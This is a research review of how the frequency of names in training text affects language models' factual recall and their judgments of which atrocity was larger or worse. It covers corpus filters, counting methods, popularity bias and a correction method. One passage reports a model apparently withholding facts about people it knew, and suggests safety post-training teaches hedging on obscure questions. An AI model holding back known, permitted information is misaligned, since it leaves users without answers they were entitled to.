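### From public text to training corpus

Text that exists only on paper cannot enter a corpus until someone scans it. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) reviews research on facts that appear rarely in training text and concludes that models do worse on history that people seldom discuss today, especially the history of communities whose records went online late or unevenly. For an atrocity, the missing records are likely to be local court files and survivor testimony.

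Bengali writing about the 1943 famine has little influence on a model trained mostly on English, however much of it exists. Models read text in short units called tokens, and the software that splits text into tokens usually works best on English. It breaks rare names and words from less common languages into many fragments. Badhe and colleagues list this among the reasons models learn those names and words poorly.

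Developers then remove duplicates, so a news agency report that 200 websites reprinted may shrink to a single copy. An atrocity known mainly from such a report would lose most of its mentions. Commemorated events should lose fewer, because each anniversary brings speeches and articles in new words.

Developers next filter the text for quality, often by training a classifier on examples they consider good, such as Wikipedia and OpenWebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted. The classifier rejects web pages that differ too much from those examples. According to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), earlier research found that such filters tend to favour text from wealthy, educated, urban areas. Other filters select for educational content, which should favour harms that schools teach about, though nobody appears to have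 measured this.

### Whose text the filters remove

In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) read 55 technical reports on language models and then tested seven filters. They took five samples of about 103,000 English documents each from Common Crawl, identified the people named in them, and calculated the share of mentions each filter would remove. They grouped people by gender and origin, using "post-colonial" for people from former colonies and minorities such as African Americans. The table gives their results for the strictest harm filter, a list of sexual and obscene words, and for two quality filters.

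| Mentions of | Word list | Filter based on Wikipedia | Filter based on OpenWebText |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western men | 2.3% | 15.1% | 44.6% |
| Post-colonial men | 1.6% | 17.2% | 42.6% |
| Western women | 4.2% | 12.7% | 33.1% |
| Post-colonial women | 3.0% | 11.2% | 33.4% |

The quality filters removed far more text than the harm filters, so they have more influence on how often a person or event appears. Neither type of filter shows a consistent gap by origin. Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that filtering affects women most. This holds for most of the harm filters, but the quality filters removed more mentions of men. The choice of filter therefore matters more than any general bias against one group.

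Mentions of people are only an indirect guide to atrocities, and filtering by a word list could remove much more of the text about atrocities. C4, a widely used web corpus, excludes every page containing a word on a blocklist that includes "rape". This filter would drop a detailed human rights report on Rwanda or Indonesia but keep a short article giving only the death toll. A model trained on the remaining text would learn less about what victims suffered, even if the event stayed prominent.

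*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) compares how four harm filters treat sentences about different groups, using 72,659 sentences that at least one of the filters had flagged. A word list flagged 99.3 per cent of the sentences that mentioned Central America, while a toxicity classifier flagged 8.1 per cent of them. The word list also flagged 61.4 per cent of the sentences about women, against 47.3 per cent of those about men. These rates show that a crude word list can account for almost all the flags on one region. They don't show how much web text about that region filters delete, because the set excludes sentences that no filter flagged.

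Two linguistics students also read 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5 per cent of what the filters flagged. One of their reasons for keeping a sentence was that it contained first-person testimony about hatred or discrimination. The sample deliberately included many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed, so the true rate of mistaken flags may be lower. Filters can also affect how well a corpus represents a dialect, and *Data Caricatures* (2025) found that open corpora often underrepresent African American Language.

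Outsiders cannot repeat these audits on the best-known models. Stranisci and Hardmeier found no description of harm filtering in the reports on GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, and most developers do not release their training text. Research on corpus frequency therefore relies heavily on smaller models with open data.

### How to count an event

Counting how often a corpus mentions an event is hard, even with the whole corpus available. One example is the Gukurahundi, the killing of mostly Ndebele civilians in western Zimbabwe between 1983 and 1987. A common estimate is about 20,000 dead, and the army's Fifth Brigade did much of the killing. Every obvious search for mentions of the Gukurahundi gives a misleading count.

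| Search term | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| "Gukurahundi" | Misses many foreign reports from the time. Also matches texts about 1979, which the party of Robert Mugabe, later Zimbabwe's leader, had named the year of Gukurahundi during the war for independence. |
| "Matabeleland massacres" | Misses writers who use the Shona name or speak of a genocide. |
| "Matabeleland" | Matches pages about the region's weather, tourism and colonial wars. |
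| "Fifth Brigade" | Matches units in many other armies. |
| "the disturbances" | A common euphemism in Zimbabwe, but people have used it for unrest all over the world. |

A survivor's account of Bhalagwe, a camp where soldiers tortured and killed detainees in 1984, might contain none of these terms. Searching for the first name alone gives too low a count, and searching for all the terms returns mostly irrelevant pages.

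In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) measured how much such problems matter. They annotated mentions of entities in English Wikipedia, about 3.6 billion tokens, using three sources. Links added by editors identify some mentions with certainty. Entity linking software uses a name's context to pick the matching entry in Wikidata, Wikipedia's companion database, so it can distinguish the city of Buffalo from the football team. A third program connects phrases such as "the team" or "his hometown" to what they refer to.

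They compared this index with plain text searches on 1,000 entities, using another language model to judge whether each passage was about the entity. The index found more correct passages for 66 to 80 per cent of entities, depending on the search method. In long lists of results, more than 97 per cent of the index's passages were still correct, while accuracy fell to 84 per cent for an exact search for the main name and 27 per cent for a case-insensitive search for all known aliases. The errors introduced by adding aliases outweighed the benefit, even though adding them seems a natural way to find an event with many names.

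Entity linking is less reliable for obscure atrocities because it can only match mentions to existing database entries. If a massacre has no entry, the software may assign its mentions to the nearest town or to a wider war. A researcher would have to create an entry before running the software, then check a sample of passages by hand.

Another method counts how often two things appear together. *From Data to Knowledge* (Christoph, Ploner and colleagues, 2025) estimates how often a corpus states a fact by counting sentences that mention both its subject and its object, including aliases. A sentence with "Boeing 747" and "Boeing" counts as evidence of who made the aircraft even if it doesn't state that. For severity, the equivalent would be to count passages that mention an event together with its death toll or an account of what victims suffered. This would partly solve the Indonesian problem,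 since an article about the murdered generals would no longer count as evidence about the later victims.

When a corpus is not public, researchers often use Wikipedia page views instead of corpus counts. Gottesman and colleagues compared several such measures and found that joint mentions of subject and answer tracked a model's accuracy better than page views did. Page views also reflect current interest, so a new film or an anniversary can raise them without changing an existing model's training data.

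### How frequency affects recall

Two papers from 2023 established the link between frequency and factual recall. Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues found that models answered a question more accurately when more training documents mentioned both its subject and its answer. Alex Mallen and colleagues found that accuracy also rose with the subject's Wikipedia page views. Later work has used fully open corpora to examine this link in more detail.

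In *NanoKnow*, Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026) studied nanochat, a family of small models trained only on FineWeb-Edu, an open collection of 97 million educational web documents. They took about 14,000 questions from two standard tests and searched the corpus for up to 100 candidate documents per question. They kept the documents that contained the answer, then used another language model to check that each one actually answered the question. About two thirds of the questions had at least one supporting document. They grouped these questions by number of supporting documents: 1–5, 6–20, 21–50 and more than 50.

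For models with around 2 billion parameters, accuracy more than doubled from the rarest group to the most frequent. The smallest models, with 561 million parameters, answered almost nothing correctly and showed no such effect. Adding a 200-word passage containing the answer to the prompt raised the best model's accuracy on one test from 28 to 53 per cent. Frequency still affected accuracy with the passage supplied, but less. Models given a passage also did slightly better if the answer had been in their training text. On the other test, the same model scored 78 per cent when it had been and 74 per cent when it had not.

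The cap of 100 documents limits what this says about famous events. The top group cannot separate an answer with 60 supporting documents from one with 60,000, so Rwanda and the Holocaust would both belong to it. Christoph and colleagues covered a wider range by training eight models with 172 to 432 million parameters on Wikipedia. The models answered 26 to 33 per cent of questions correctly when the fact had fewer than 1,024 joint mentions, and 79 to 89 per cent when it had more. The researchers also fitted a curve to the chance of a correct answer:

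P(correct) = 1 − 0.88 / (1 + x)^α

Here x is the number of joint mentions, and a higher α means that a model learns more from each one. The best model had an α of 0.12. Its predicted accuracy is 12 per cent with no mentions, 34 per cent with 10, and 62 per cent with 1,000. Each tenfold increase in mentions removes about a quarter of the remaining errors. The curve underestimates accuracy on common facts, since this model got 85 per cent right above 1,024 mentions, but it shows that each further mention helps less. A hundred extra documents could greatly improve a model's knowledge of the Gukurahundi but would add almost nothing to its knowledge of the Holocaust.

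A count taken at the end of training also misses a lot of earlier learning and forgetting. Gottesman and colleagues trained models on their annotated Wikipedia and tested the largest, with 1 billion parameters, every 20,000 steps. It learned and forgot frequent facts more often than rare ones. At some point it forgot 5.2 per cent of the facts with over 1,000 joint mentions, and it learned 8 per cent of those with only 1 to 10. For frequent facts, the model also did better when the text had named both subject and answer instead of using a pronoun or description. Writing that refers to a massacre as "the tragedy" or "the events of that year" may therefore teach a model less than its volume suggests.

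All of these results are correlations. Frequently mentioned facts may also be simpler or better explained, so frequency might not be what makes them easy to learn. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) tested this by changing the documents and training again. They used OLMo 2, an open model whose developers published the training text in its original order, along with saved copies of the model from different stages of training. They identified facts, such as the capital of a country, that the model first learned at a given stage, and went back to the text it had been trained on just before.

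In one experiment, they replaced every document in that stretch that mentioned both the subject and the object. Accuracy on the chosen facts fell, but it stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above the score from always guessing the most common answer. Replacing every document that mentioned either one stopped the model from learning the facts. In a third experiment, they moved the documents that mentioned both to an earlier stage, and the model learned many of the facts sooner. Accuracy on other facts hardly changed in any experiment, so the documents mainly affected the facts they were about.

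These experiments are good evidence that training text causes factual learning. They also show the limits of counting joint mentions, because much of what the model learned came from documents that mentioned only half of the fact. If severity works the same way, speeches, novels and lesson plans about an atrocity could influence a model's judgment even when they give no death toll. But the experiments covered only short stretches early in training, and removing every mention meant replacing 17 to 44 per cent of the documents in a stretch. According to Nadkarni and colleagues, Kandpal's team similarly removed 30 per cent of an entire corpus before training a new model from scratch.

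### What models know about world history

If models' knowledge of history depended only on how often topics appear in their training text, they should know recent Western history best. *Large Language Models' Expert-level Global History Knowledge Benchmark (HiST-LLM)*, by Hauser, Kondor and colleagues, tested this in 2024 with Seshat, a database in which historians and research assistants record the features of past societies. The version used has 36,000 entries on about 600 societies. A typical question is whether a society had a feature such as writing, and the model chooses among present, absent, inferred present and inferred absent. The inferred answers apply when historians have only indirect evidence.

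Seven models scored between 33.6 and 46 per cent, where random guessing would give 25. The best was GPT-4 Turbo, which had scored 95.8 per cent on a widely used set of high-school world history questions. School history covers a small part of the past that is written about repeatedly, so a model can do well on it and still know little about most societies. The low scores may also reflect the difficulty of telling direct from indirect evidence, a distinction that matters equally for death tolls.

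The regional results only partly fit the frequency account. The more advanced models did worst on Oceania and sub-Saharan Africa and best on the Americas, but the gaps between regions were fairly small. All models did better on earlier periods, although historians have more evidence about later ones. Hauser and colleagues drew mainly on English-language scholarship. They mostly covered societies between 4000 BCE and 1850, so the test includes neither the Rwandan genocide nor the 1965 killings in Indonesia.

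Research since then has mostly tested other historical skills. *Can LLMs Act as Historians?* (2026) gave 18 models 400 questions based on China's imperial examinations, with more than 10,000 scoring criteria, and found that even the strongest struggled with complex research questions. The review *Reasoning4Sciences* (June 2026) reported that nobody had systematically tested models built for extended reasoning, such as o1 and DeepSeek-R1, on historical tasks. Models have improved greatly since 2024, so the HiST-LLM scores are weak evidence of the best current models' historical knowledge. Few studies have tested models directly on atrocities, though models have been less accurate about lesser-known massacres in Ukraine.

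### Facts a model lacks and facts it does not use

A wrong answer about an obscure atrocity can have two causes. The model may never have learned the death toll, or it may have learned the toll but failed to recall it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, separated these causes using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and 13 models. To test whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the original passage up to the missing words and had it complete the sentence, or asked it a question right after the passage. To test recall, they asked four questions without the passage. Two asked for the second half of the fact and two for the first, each in different wording.

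GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95 to 98 per cent of the facts, but when they answered without reasoning first, they failed to recall a quarter to a third of them. Storage rates for popular and rare facts differed by only a few percentage points, while recall rates often differed by more than 25. Reasoning before answering let models recall 40 to 65 per cent of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly.

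Part of the gap comes from the definitions, because a model counted as having stored a fact if it passed either of two tests but had to pass all four questions to count as knowing it. The facts also came from Wikipedia, which developers tend to include in full in training data. An atrocity that appears only in a scanned report or a local newspaper may still be missing. For well-documented events with a Wikipedia article, however, the results from Calderon and colleagues make it plausible that a large model stores the main facts about both events in a matched pair and recalls those about the famous one more easily.

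A model may also recall one figure and omit other equally well-documented ones. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tested 32 models on 1,094 questions about little-known facts for which sources give more than one account. The three strongest models almost always recalled at least one account, but models often left some out. Open-weight models with fewer than 10 billion parameters recalled every account only 5.5 per cent of the time on average, and the best model with over a trillion parameters did so 52 per cent of the time. Sources often give more than one estimate of a death toll, so a model might recall only one estimate for Indonesia but the whole range for Rwanda.

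Open-ended questions show which facts a model mentions. In *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski (2026) asked models for all the information they had about a subject, then checked the answers against the subject's Wikipedia article and up to 20 web documents. Precision is the share of the model's statements that these sources support, and recall is the share of facts in the sources that the model mentions. In one experiment, they compared 200 subjects at each of three levels of popularity, measured by the number of facts about each subject in Wikidata.

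| Model | Precision, least to most popular | Recall, least to most popular |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 69%, 64%, 62% | 34%, 34%, 47% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37%, 43%, 48% | 35%, 37%, 47% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 46%, 43%, 43% | 9%, 9%, 9% |

GPT-5.4 mentioned more of the known facts about popular subjects but also made more unsupported statements about them. The test itself may explain some of this. The prompt suggested 50 to 100 facts for very popular subjects and as few as 5 to 10 for others, which encourages longer and less careful answers about popular ones. A true statement about a famous subject could also count as unsupported because the 20 web documents did not include it. But DeepSeek V3.2 had the same prompt and did better on both measures for popular subjects, so fame does not make every model less precise.

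Models can also leave out facts they learned in training. In a related experiment, GPT-5.4 returned no facts for 32 of 100 people, but for at most 16 subjects in any other category. Giordano and Razniewski suspect it was deliberately abstaining, possibly because of safety training. Badhe and colleagues similarly argue that post-training can teach models to hedge on obscure questions to avoid mistakes. A model that answers cautiously about the Gukurahundi may therefore still have learned about it.

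The two causes need different remedies. If a model never learned the toll, it may decline to answer, guess, or give the figure for a better-reported attack, and only a document with the right evidence will reliably help. If it learned the toll but does not use it, asking for the toll before the comparison may be enough.

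## How a better-known event can be judged the larger one

A model that has learned the death tolls of two massacres can still name the wrong one as deadlier, because it may rely on how familiar each event is instead of comparing the tolls. Psychologists have studied this shortcut in people since the 1970s, and researchers have recently measured it in language models, mostly with questions about rivers, countries and other things that have a definite size.

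### Availability and recognition in people

In *Availability*, Tversky and Kahneman (1973) proposed that people often judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. They asked 152 people whether each of five letters, including K and R, appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common as the third letter, but 105 people chose the first for most of the letters. Words that start with K are easier to think of than words with K as the third letter. In another version of the study, paying people for accuracy made no difference.

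Tversky and Kahneman considered availability a generally useful clue to frequency, because common things are usually easier to recall. People also judge ease of recall well. In another experiment, some people had seven seconds to estimate how many flowers, Russian novelists or other items they could name in two minutes, while others named as many as they could. Across 16 categories, the estimates and the counts correlated at 0.93. Errors in judging frequency arise when something other than frequency makes examples easy to recall.

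In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978), Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues asked 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon to compare 106 pairs of causes of death. For each pair, participants chose the cause that killed more people in the United States and estimated how many times more. Strokes killed 85 per cent more people than all accidents combined, but only 20 per cent of the students and 23 per cent of the League members chose strokes. On average, the students thought accidents killed 25 times as many people as strokes. Fewer than a third of each group knew that suicide killed more people than homicide. Most students also chose tornadoes over asthma, although asthma killed about 20 times as many people.

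Lichtenstein and colleagues found that people generally identified the deadlier of two causes when it killed at least twice as many as the other, but often failed when the gap was smaller. Many estimates for Rwanda and Indonesia differ by less than a factor of two. The researchers attributed the errors partly to uneven exposure and to how memorable each cause was, and found that people could not correct for these influences when told to avoid them. Pachur (2024) disputes part of this conclusion in *The perception of dramatic risks*, arguing that media coverage of dramatic risks is biased but people's minds are not. If so, heavy coverage of an event does not automatically distort readers' judgments.

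The psychologists Daniel Goldstein and Gerd Gigerenzer described an even simpler shortcut, the recognition heuristic. Someone who recognises only one of two things guesses that it is the larger. In their best-known example, about two thirds of a group of American students knew that San Diego had more inhabitants than San Antonio. All the German students they asked got it right, although many had never heard of San Antonio. How well the shortcut works depends on what Goldstein and Gigerenzer called recognition validity:

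recognition validity = R / (R + W)

Among pairs where a person recognises exactly one item, R is the number in which the recognised item is larger, and W is the number in which it is smaller. If R/(R + W) is above 0.5, choosing the recognised item is more accurate than guessing. This shortcut works well for cities because large cities are in the news more, but it can fail badly when something unrelated to size determines which names people hear.

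Someone who has heard of the Rwandan genocide but not of the Indonesian killings could use the recognition heuristic to judge which was larger. A large language model has usually encountered both names, but one more often than the other, so the availability heuristic is the closer comparison.

### Models that contradict their own numbers

Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, tested ten open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters on questions such as which of two rivers is longer. They used ten numerical attributes:

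- the populations of countries and of cities
- the heights of mountains and of buildings
- the lengths of rivers
- the seating capacities of stadiums
- student numbers at universities
- the atomic numbers of elements
- the heat of chilli peppers
- the social media followings of well-known people

Each model compared every pair in response to 12 prompts. There were six wordings, each asking for either the larger or the smaller item, and each wording appeared with the names in both orders. Each model also gave the numbers in response to separate prompts, so its choices could be checked against its own figures.

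The models' choices often did not match the numbers they produced. A model might give a greater length for one river and then pick the other as longer. For every model, ranking the pairs by these numbers was more accurate than asking for the comparison directly. The smallest models' direct comparisons were barely better than chance. Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B produced numbers that ranked pairs more accurately than those of some much larger models, but their direct comparisons were less accurate than those models', so their mistakes came largely from failing to use what they had learned.

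Lehmann and colleagues then examined three cues that a model might use instead: popularity (measured by page views), the order of the names in the question, and association with words about size, such as how closely a river's name is linked to "longest" in ordinary text.

Reliance on these cues is hard to distinguish from knowledge because the cues often give the right answer. The more popular item was also the larger in 68 per cent of country pairs, 61 per cent of river pairs and half of building pairs. This was true of only 24 per cent of chemical element pairs, since familiar elements such as hydrogen and carbon have low atomic numbers. A model that always picked the more popular item would therefore score above chance on countries without using any information about their size, but well below chance on elements.

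To separate the cues, the researchers built a balanced subset of questions. They sorted every question by whether popularity pointed to the correct answer, and did the same for name order, word association and the model's own numbers. Four yes-or-no features give 16 combinations, and the subset contains equally many questions from each. Popularity is therefore right in exactly half the questions, and it is no more likely to be right when the model's numbers are. They measured the influence of each cue with a risk ratio:

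RR = P(correct answer | cue points to the correct answer) / P(correct answer | cue points to the wrong answer)

A ratio of 1 means that the cue makes no difference. For popularity, the ratios were about 1.1 to 1.25 in models of all sizes. At those ratios, a model that was right 60 per cent of the time when the less famous item was larger would be right 66 to 75 per cent of the time when the more famous item was larger. Word association had a weaker effect, with ratios of about 1.05 to 1.15.

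Name order had the largest effect of the three cues in every model. The smallest Qwen3 model, with 1.7 billion parameters, was almost twice as likely to be right when the larger item was in the position it tended to choose. Order can affect larger models too. In *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which used a different set of pairwise choices, swapping the order changed 30 per cent of GPT-4o-mini's answers, 56 per cent of Llama-3.3-70B's and 66 per cent of Qwen2.5-72B's. Someone who asks a model only once whether Rwanda or Indonesia was worse could easily mistake an order effect for a judgment about the events.

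The balanced subset controls only for the cues that Lehmann and colleagues measured. They calculated how strong an unmeasured cause would have to be to produce each result, and found that a fairly weak one could account for the popularity effect. Famous items might have names that are easier for a model to process. But the ratio stayed above 1 in models from four families, so popularity or something closely tied to it probably influences the models' choices.

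Larger models were better at using their numbers selectively. They relied on the numbers most when the two figures were far apart, and used the surface cues more often when the figures were inaccurate or changed with the wording of the question. Lehmann and colleagues compared the gap between the stated figures in cases where a model followed its numbers with the gap in cases where it followed the cues. The difference was only 0.04 standard deviations at 1 billion parameters, but 0.79 at 32 billion.

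This policy is sensible because rough figures are enough to rank the Nile above a local stream, but not to rank two similar rivers. It also means that fame should have the most influence when comparing atrocities with similar tolls and uncertain estimates. People had the most trouble with such pairs in the 1978 experiment.

### What written reasoning changes

Lehmann and colleagues repeated the test with the three Qwen3 models, this time letting them write out their reasoning before answering. Accuracy rose by 5 to 9 percentage points, and agreement between the answers and the models' stated numbers rose by almost the same amount. On the balanced subset, popularity, name order and word association had almost no remaining effect on the models with 8 and 32 billion parameters, but all three still affected the smallest model.

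In many cases a model seemed to choose an answer first and then produce numbers to justify it. In others, the numbers it recalled while reasoning differed from those it gave when asked directly. Asked directly for the heights of two mountains, Qwen3-32B gave 2,160 metres for Mount Davis in the United States (true height 979) and 1,686 metres for the Grand Colombier in France (true height 1,534), which ranks them the wrong way round. While reasoning about which was lower, however, it recalled 1,482 metres for Mount Davis and 1,547 for the Grand Colombier, and so answered correctly.

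Reasoning can therefore improve a model's answer without reliably showing how the model reached it. If a model lists death tolls and then names the event with the higher one, the list may or may not have determined the choice. A researcher could test this by changing the tolls and asking again.

### How training text produces the shortcut

Tests of finished models cannot show where a popularity effect comes from. In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained models with 163 million parameters from scratch on about a billion tokens, varying how often the training text mentioned each name. Models this small cannot learn to compare countries from ordinary text alone, so the researchers mixed in short sentences stating which of two countries was larger.

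At regular points in training, the researchers asked the language model to compare pairs of countries. They then fitted a statistical model to predict its answers from three factors: how often each country had appeared in the training text so far, which country came first in the question, and the countries' true sizes. They removed one factor at a time and measured how much worse the predictions became. A large drop in accuracy meant that the removed factor had been important to the language model's choices.

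When comparison sentences made up 0.1 per cent of the text, the model went through three phases. It first chose the country that appeared more often in the text, a tendency that peaked after 200 training steps. It then favoured whichever country was in a particular position in the question. From about step 2,500, it increasingly chose the country that was actually larger. With 0.01 per cent or none of these sentences, it never progressed beyond favouring a position. With 1 per cent, it went directly from choosing the more frequent country to choosing the larger one. It could also compare pairs of countries that never appeared together in the added sentences, so it had not just memorised the answers.

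The frequency phase looked much the same regardless of the share of comparison sentences, which suggested that the ordinary text was responsible. In ordinary text, a few country names are very common and many are rare, a pattern called a Zipfian distribution. In the mixture used for these runs, the most common country appeared about 6,800 times as often as the rarest. Chan and colleagues trained other models on a nearly uniform mixture, in which the most common country appeared 11 times as often as the rarest. In those models, the frequency phase almost disappeared, and they learned the correct comparison sooner.

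This is direct evidence that uneven mentions cause the shortcut, at least in small models. The researchers acknowledge, however, that they had to select different documents to even out the mentions, which also changed the subject matter of the text. For comparisons of people's birth years, the early phase depended more on whether the added sentences mentioned people unevenly than on the ordinary text. Uneven exposure to names in either source strengthened the models' tendency to choose the familiar one.

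The tendency weakened during training on the uneven text but never disappeared. Even late in training, the models were more accurate when the correct country was also the one mentioned more often.

### Larger models trained on ordinary text

Chan and colleagues then studied saved copies of OLMo-2, an open family of models with 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters, which had received no added comparison sentences. For the largest model, they extended the test to nine comparisons, including film box-office takings and university endowments, and asked each question in both directions, making 18 versions. In the earliest available copy, saved after 9 billion tokens of training, frequency was the best predictor of the model's answers in 15 of the 18. Eight of those 15 asked for the smaller, older or poorer item, for which the famous name is usually the wrong answer, so at this stage the model was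 choosing familiar names more than judging size.

The models with 1 and 7 billion parameters never learned to compare countries by area. The 13-billion model learned to do so after about a trillion tokens, and the 32-billion model after about 400 billion. By the end of this training stage, the largest model chose the correct country in both name orders for 78 per cent of pairs and the wrong country in both orders for 9 per cent. For the rest, its answer changed with the order. When it compared universities by student numbers, it was right in both orders for only 53 per cent of pairs. Rerunning the training of a 32-billion model with evened-out text would be too expensive, so the evidence for causation comes only from the small models.

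### Weighing mentions against size

Chan and colleagues illustrate the problem with France and Brazil. The OLMo-2 training text mentions France 211.5 million times and Brazil 67.3 million times, but France covers about 552,000 square kilometres and Brazil 8.51 million. A logistic model, the kind they fitted, combines these facts into a score z and converts it to a probability:

z = b + f × ln(mentions of France / mentions of Brazil) + v × ln(area of France / area of Brazil)

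P(model answers "France") = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The weights f and v say how much mentions and area count. The term b captures a preference for a position in the question, so it changes sign when the names swap places. The two logarithms are:

ln(211.5 / 67.3) = 1.15

ln(0.552 / 8.51) = −2.74

France leads on mentions, and Brazil leads on area by a larger amount. The table shows the results for three sets of weights invented for illustration. These weights apply to the raw logarithms, whereas Chan and colleagues rescaled their variables before fitting.

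| Phase | b when France comes first | f | v | P("France"), named first | P("France"), named second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 0 | 1 | 0 | 76% | 76% |
| Position | 2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 89% | 13% |
| Correct comparison | 0 | 0.3 | 1 | 8% | 8% |

In the last row, mentions still have a small effect, but Brazil is so much larger that the text would have to mention France more than 9,000 times as often as Brazil for the model to rank France higher.

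Two atrocities can be much closer in size than France and Brazil are. The Srebrenica massacre killed about 8,000 people and the Gukurahundi about 20,000, a ratio of 2.5. Using the same weights, a model asked which killed more people would favour Srebrenica once the text mentioned it about 21 times as often as the Gukurahundi. If the tolls were equal, any difference in mentions would decide the answer. A remaining bias that doesn't change the answer for France and Brazil could therefore decide it for two atrocities with similar tolls, even in a model that compares most things correctly.

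### Famous wrong answers

Fame might affect how models choose among four answers in the same way as it affects how they compare two sizes, though the tasks differ. Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, tested this on 22 open models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. They took 12,210 factual questions, had GPT-4o suggest 20 wrong answers to each, and measured each answer's fame by its Wikipedia page views. They then built several versions of each question with the same correct answer but different wrong ones. The three wrong answers were all more famous than the correct one in the "popular trap" version, and all less famous in the "reverse control".

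Most of the reported correlation of −0.88 between being correct and choosing a popular answer in the trap comes from the design rather than from a bias toward popular answers. The correct answer in the trap is always the least famous option, so every mistake counts as choosing a more popular one. A model guessing at random would also show a strong negative correlation.

Accuracy is a better test, because it should be lower in the trap than in the reverse control if fame misleads models. On average it was nearly the same, at 43.8 per cent in the trap and 43.3 per cent in the control. Abdallah and colleagues report that 29 per cent of the mistakes in the trap were on questions that the same model answered correctly in the control. Because the averages are so close, however, the models must also have answered about as many questions correctly in the trap but wrongly in the control. Abdallah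 and colleagues suggest that some very famous wrong answers are easy to rule out because they have little to do with the question, which could hide a real bias towards famous answers.

Another version gives clearer evidence. Its correct answer was "None of the above", and the wrong answers were one very famous name and two obscure ones. Models chose the famous name 34 per cent of the time and the correct answer 11 per cent, which leaves 55 per cent for the two obscure names, or about 27 per cent each. They thus chose the famous name about a quarter more often than an obscure one, a modest preference similar in size to the one Lehmann and colleagues found. The famous name may also have been slightly more plausible, since popularity and plausibility were weakly correlated.

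Stronger models lost accuracy in the trap. On 874 questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 67.3 per cent in the reverse control and 58.7 per cent in the trap, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 64.6 and 55.4 per cent. The reasoning model o1-mini scored 70.1 per cent with randomly chosen wrong answers and 64.5 per cent in the trap. Perhaps famous wrong answers reduce accuracy only when a model has enough information about them to treat them as plausible.

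Telling the open models to ignore popularity, or to think through each option, improved their accuracy in the trap by at most 4 points. This seems to conflict with what Lehmann and colleagues found about reasoning. But the standard scoring in this experiment took the answer letter with the highest probability, so models told to think may not have written out any reasoning.

### Correcting for popularity

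Abdallah and colleagues also developed a correction called PopDebias. It treats the probability that a model gives each answer as partly a product of the answer's fame, and tries to remove that part. The method estimates a bias strength, b, for each question from features such as the model's confidence and the popularity of its preferred answer. It learns how to do this from a small set of questions with known answers. It then multiplies each answer's probability by a weight:

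weight = 1 − b × (popularity of the answer / popularity of the most popular answer)

In the worked example, a model gives answer A a probability of 40 per cent and the correct answer, C, 20 per cent. A's popularity is 0.92, C's is 0.35, and b is 0.732. A's weight is 0.268 and C's is 0.722. After the method rescales all four probabilities to add up to 100 per cent, A has 22 per cent and C has 30 per cent, so the model's choice changes to C. A final step makes the model less confident but does not change its choice.

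| Wrong answers | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 42.5% | 49.6% |
| All more famous than the correct one | 43.8% | 75.8% |
| All less famous than the correct one | 43.3% | 45.8% |

The 32-point gain in the trap is limited evidence that the method works, because always choosing the least famous answer would score 100 per cent there, and any method that penalises fame will do well. The 7-point gain with random wrong answers is more informative, although the correct answers in these datasets also tended to be obscure. Accuracy did not fall in the reverse control, which is encouraging because a crude penalty on fame would have lowered it there.

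Applying such a correction to atrocities would be risky. The method needs questions with known answers to learn how strong the bias is, and questions about overall severity have none. The correction could also lower the rating of the Holocaust simply because it is famous. A correction could be justified for death tolls, where researchers can compare a model's choices with published ranges, but asking the model to state the tolls first would be simpler.

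### From size to severity

Models may be more likely to use shortcuts when comparing massacres than when comparing the lengths of rivers, because there is no standard measure of how bad a massacre was overall. Larger models in the experiments by Lehmann and colleagues relied more on surface cues when their own numbers were unreliable, and a model may put the death toll in Indonesia at half a million in one answer and a million in the next. Models in the experiments by Chan and colleagues learned to compare correctly only after seeing enough examples. Training text contains many facts about the sizes of countries, but careful comparisons of two little-known massacres must be rare, partly because many scholars refuse to rank them. A model may therefore never see enough of these comparisons to learn a better method than relying on familiarity.

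There are also reasons to expect models to rely less on fame when judging atrocities. Writers describe atrocities in moral language, so a model can learn something about each event's severity without inferring it from the number of mentions. A detailed report on torture at Bhalagwe might influence a model's judgment more than a hundred passing references to another camp. Post-training may also make models more careful with questions about mass killing than with questions about rivers.

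Word association was the weakest of the three cues for physical size, but it could be much stronger for severity, because speeches and memorial websites repeatedly describe commemorated events in moral language such as "horrific" and "unimaginable". How often these words appear depends partly on what happened and partly on how often people commemorate it. A test that controlled only for the number of mentions would miss the effect of this language.

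The size experiments apply best to narrow questions. The Bengal famine killed an estimated 1.5 to 3 million people, at least twice Verpoorten's estimate of the number of Tutsi killed in the Rwandan genocide. If a model outputs these tolls and then names Rwanda as the deadlier event, it makes the same mistake that Lehmann and colleagues found with rivers. If it names Rwanda as the worse event, the answer may simply reflect the weight given to intent. A popularity ratio like Lehmann and colleagues' also requires a correct answer to every question, so it can be calculated for deaths or the share of a group killed, but not for overall severity.

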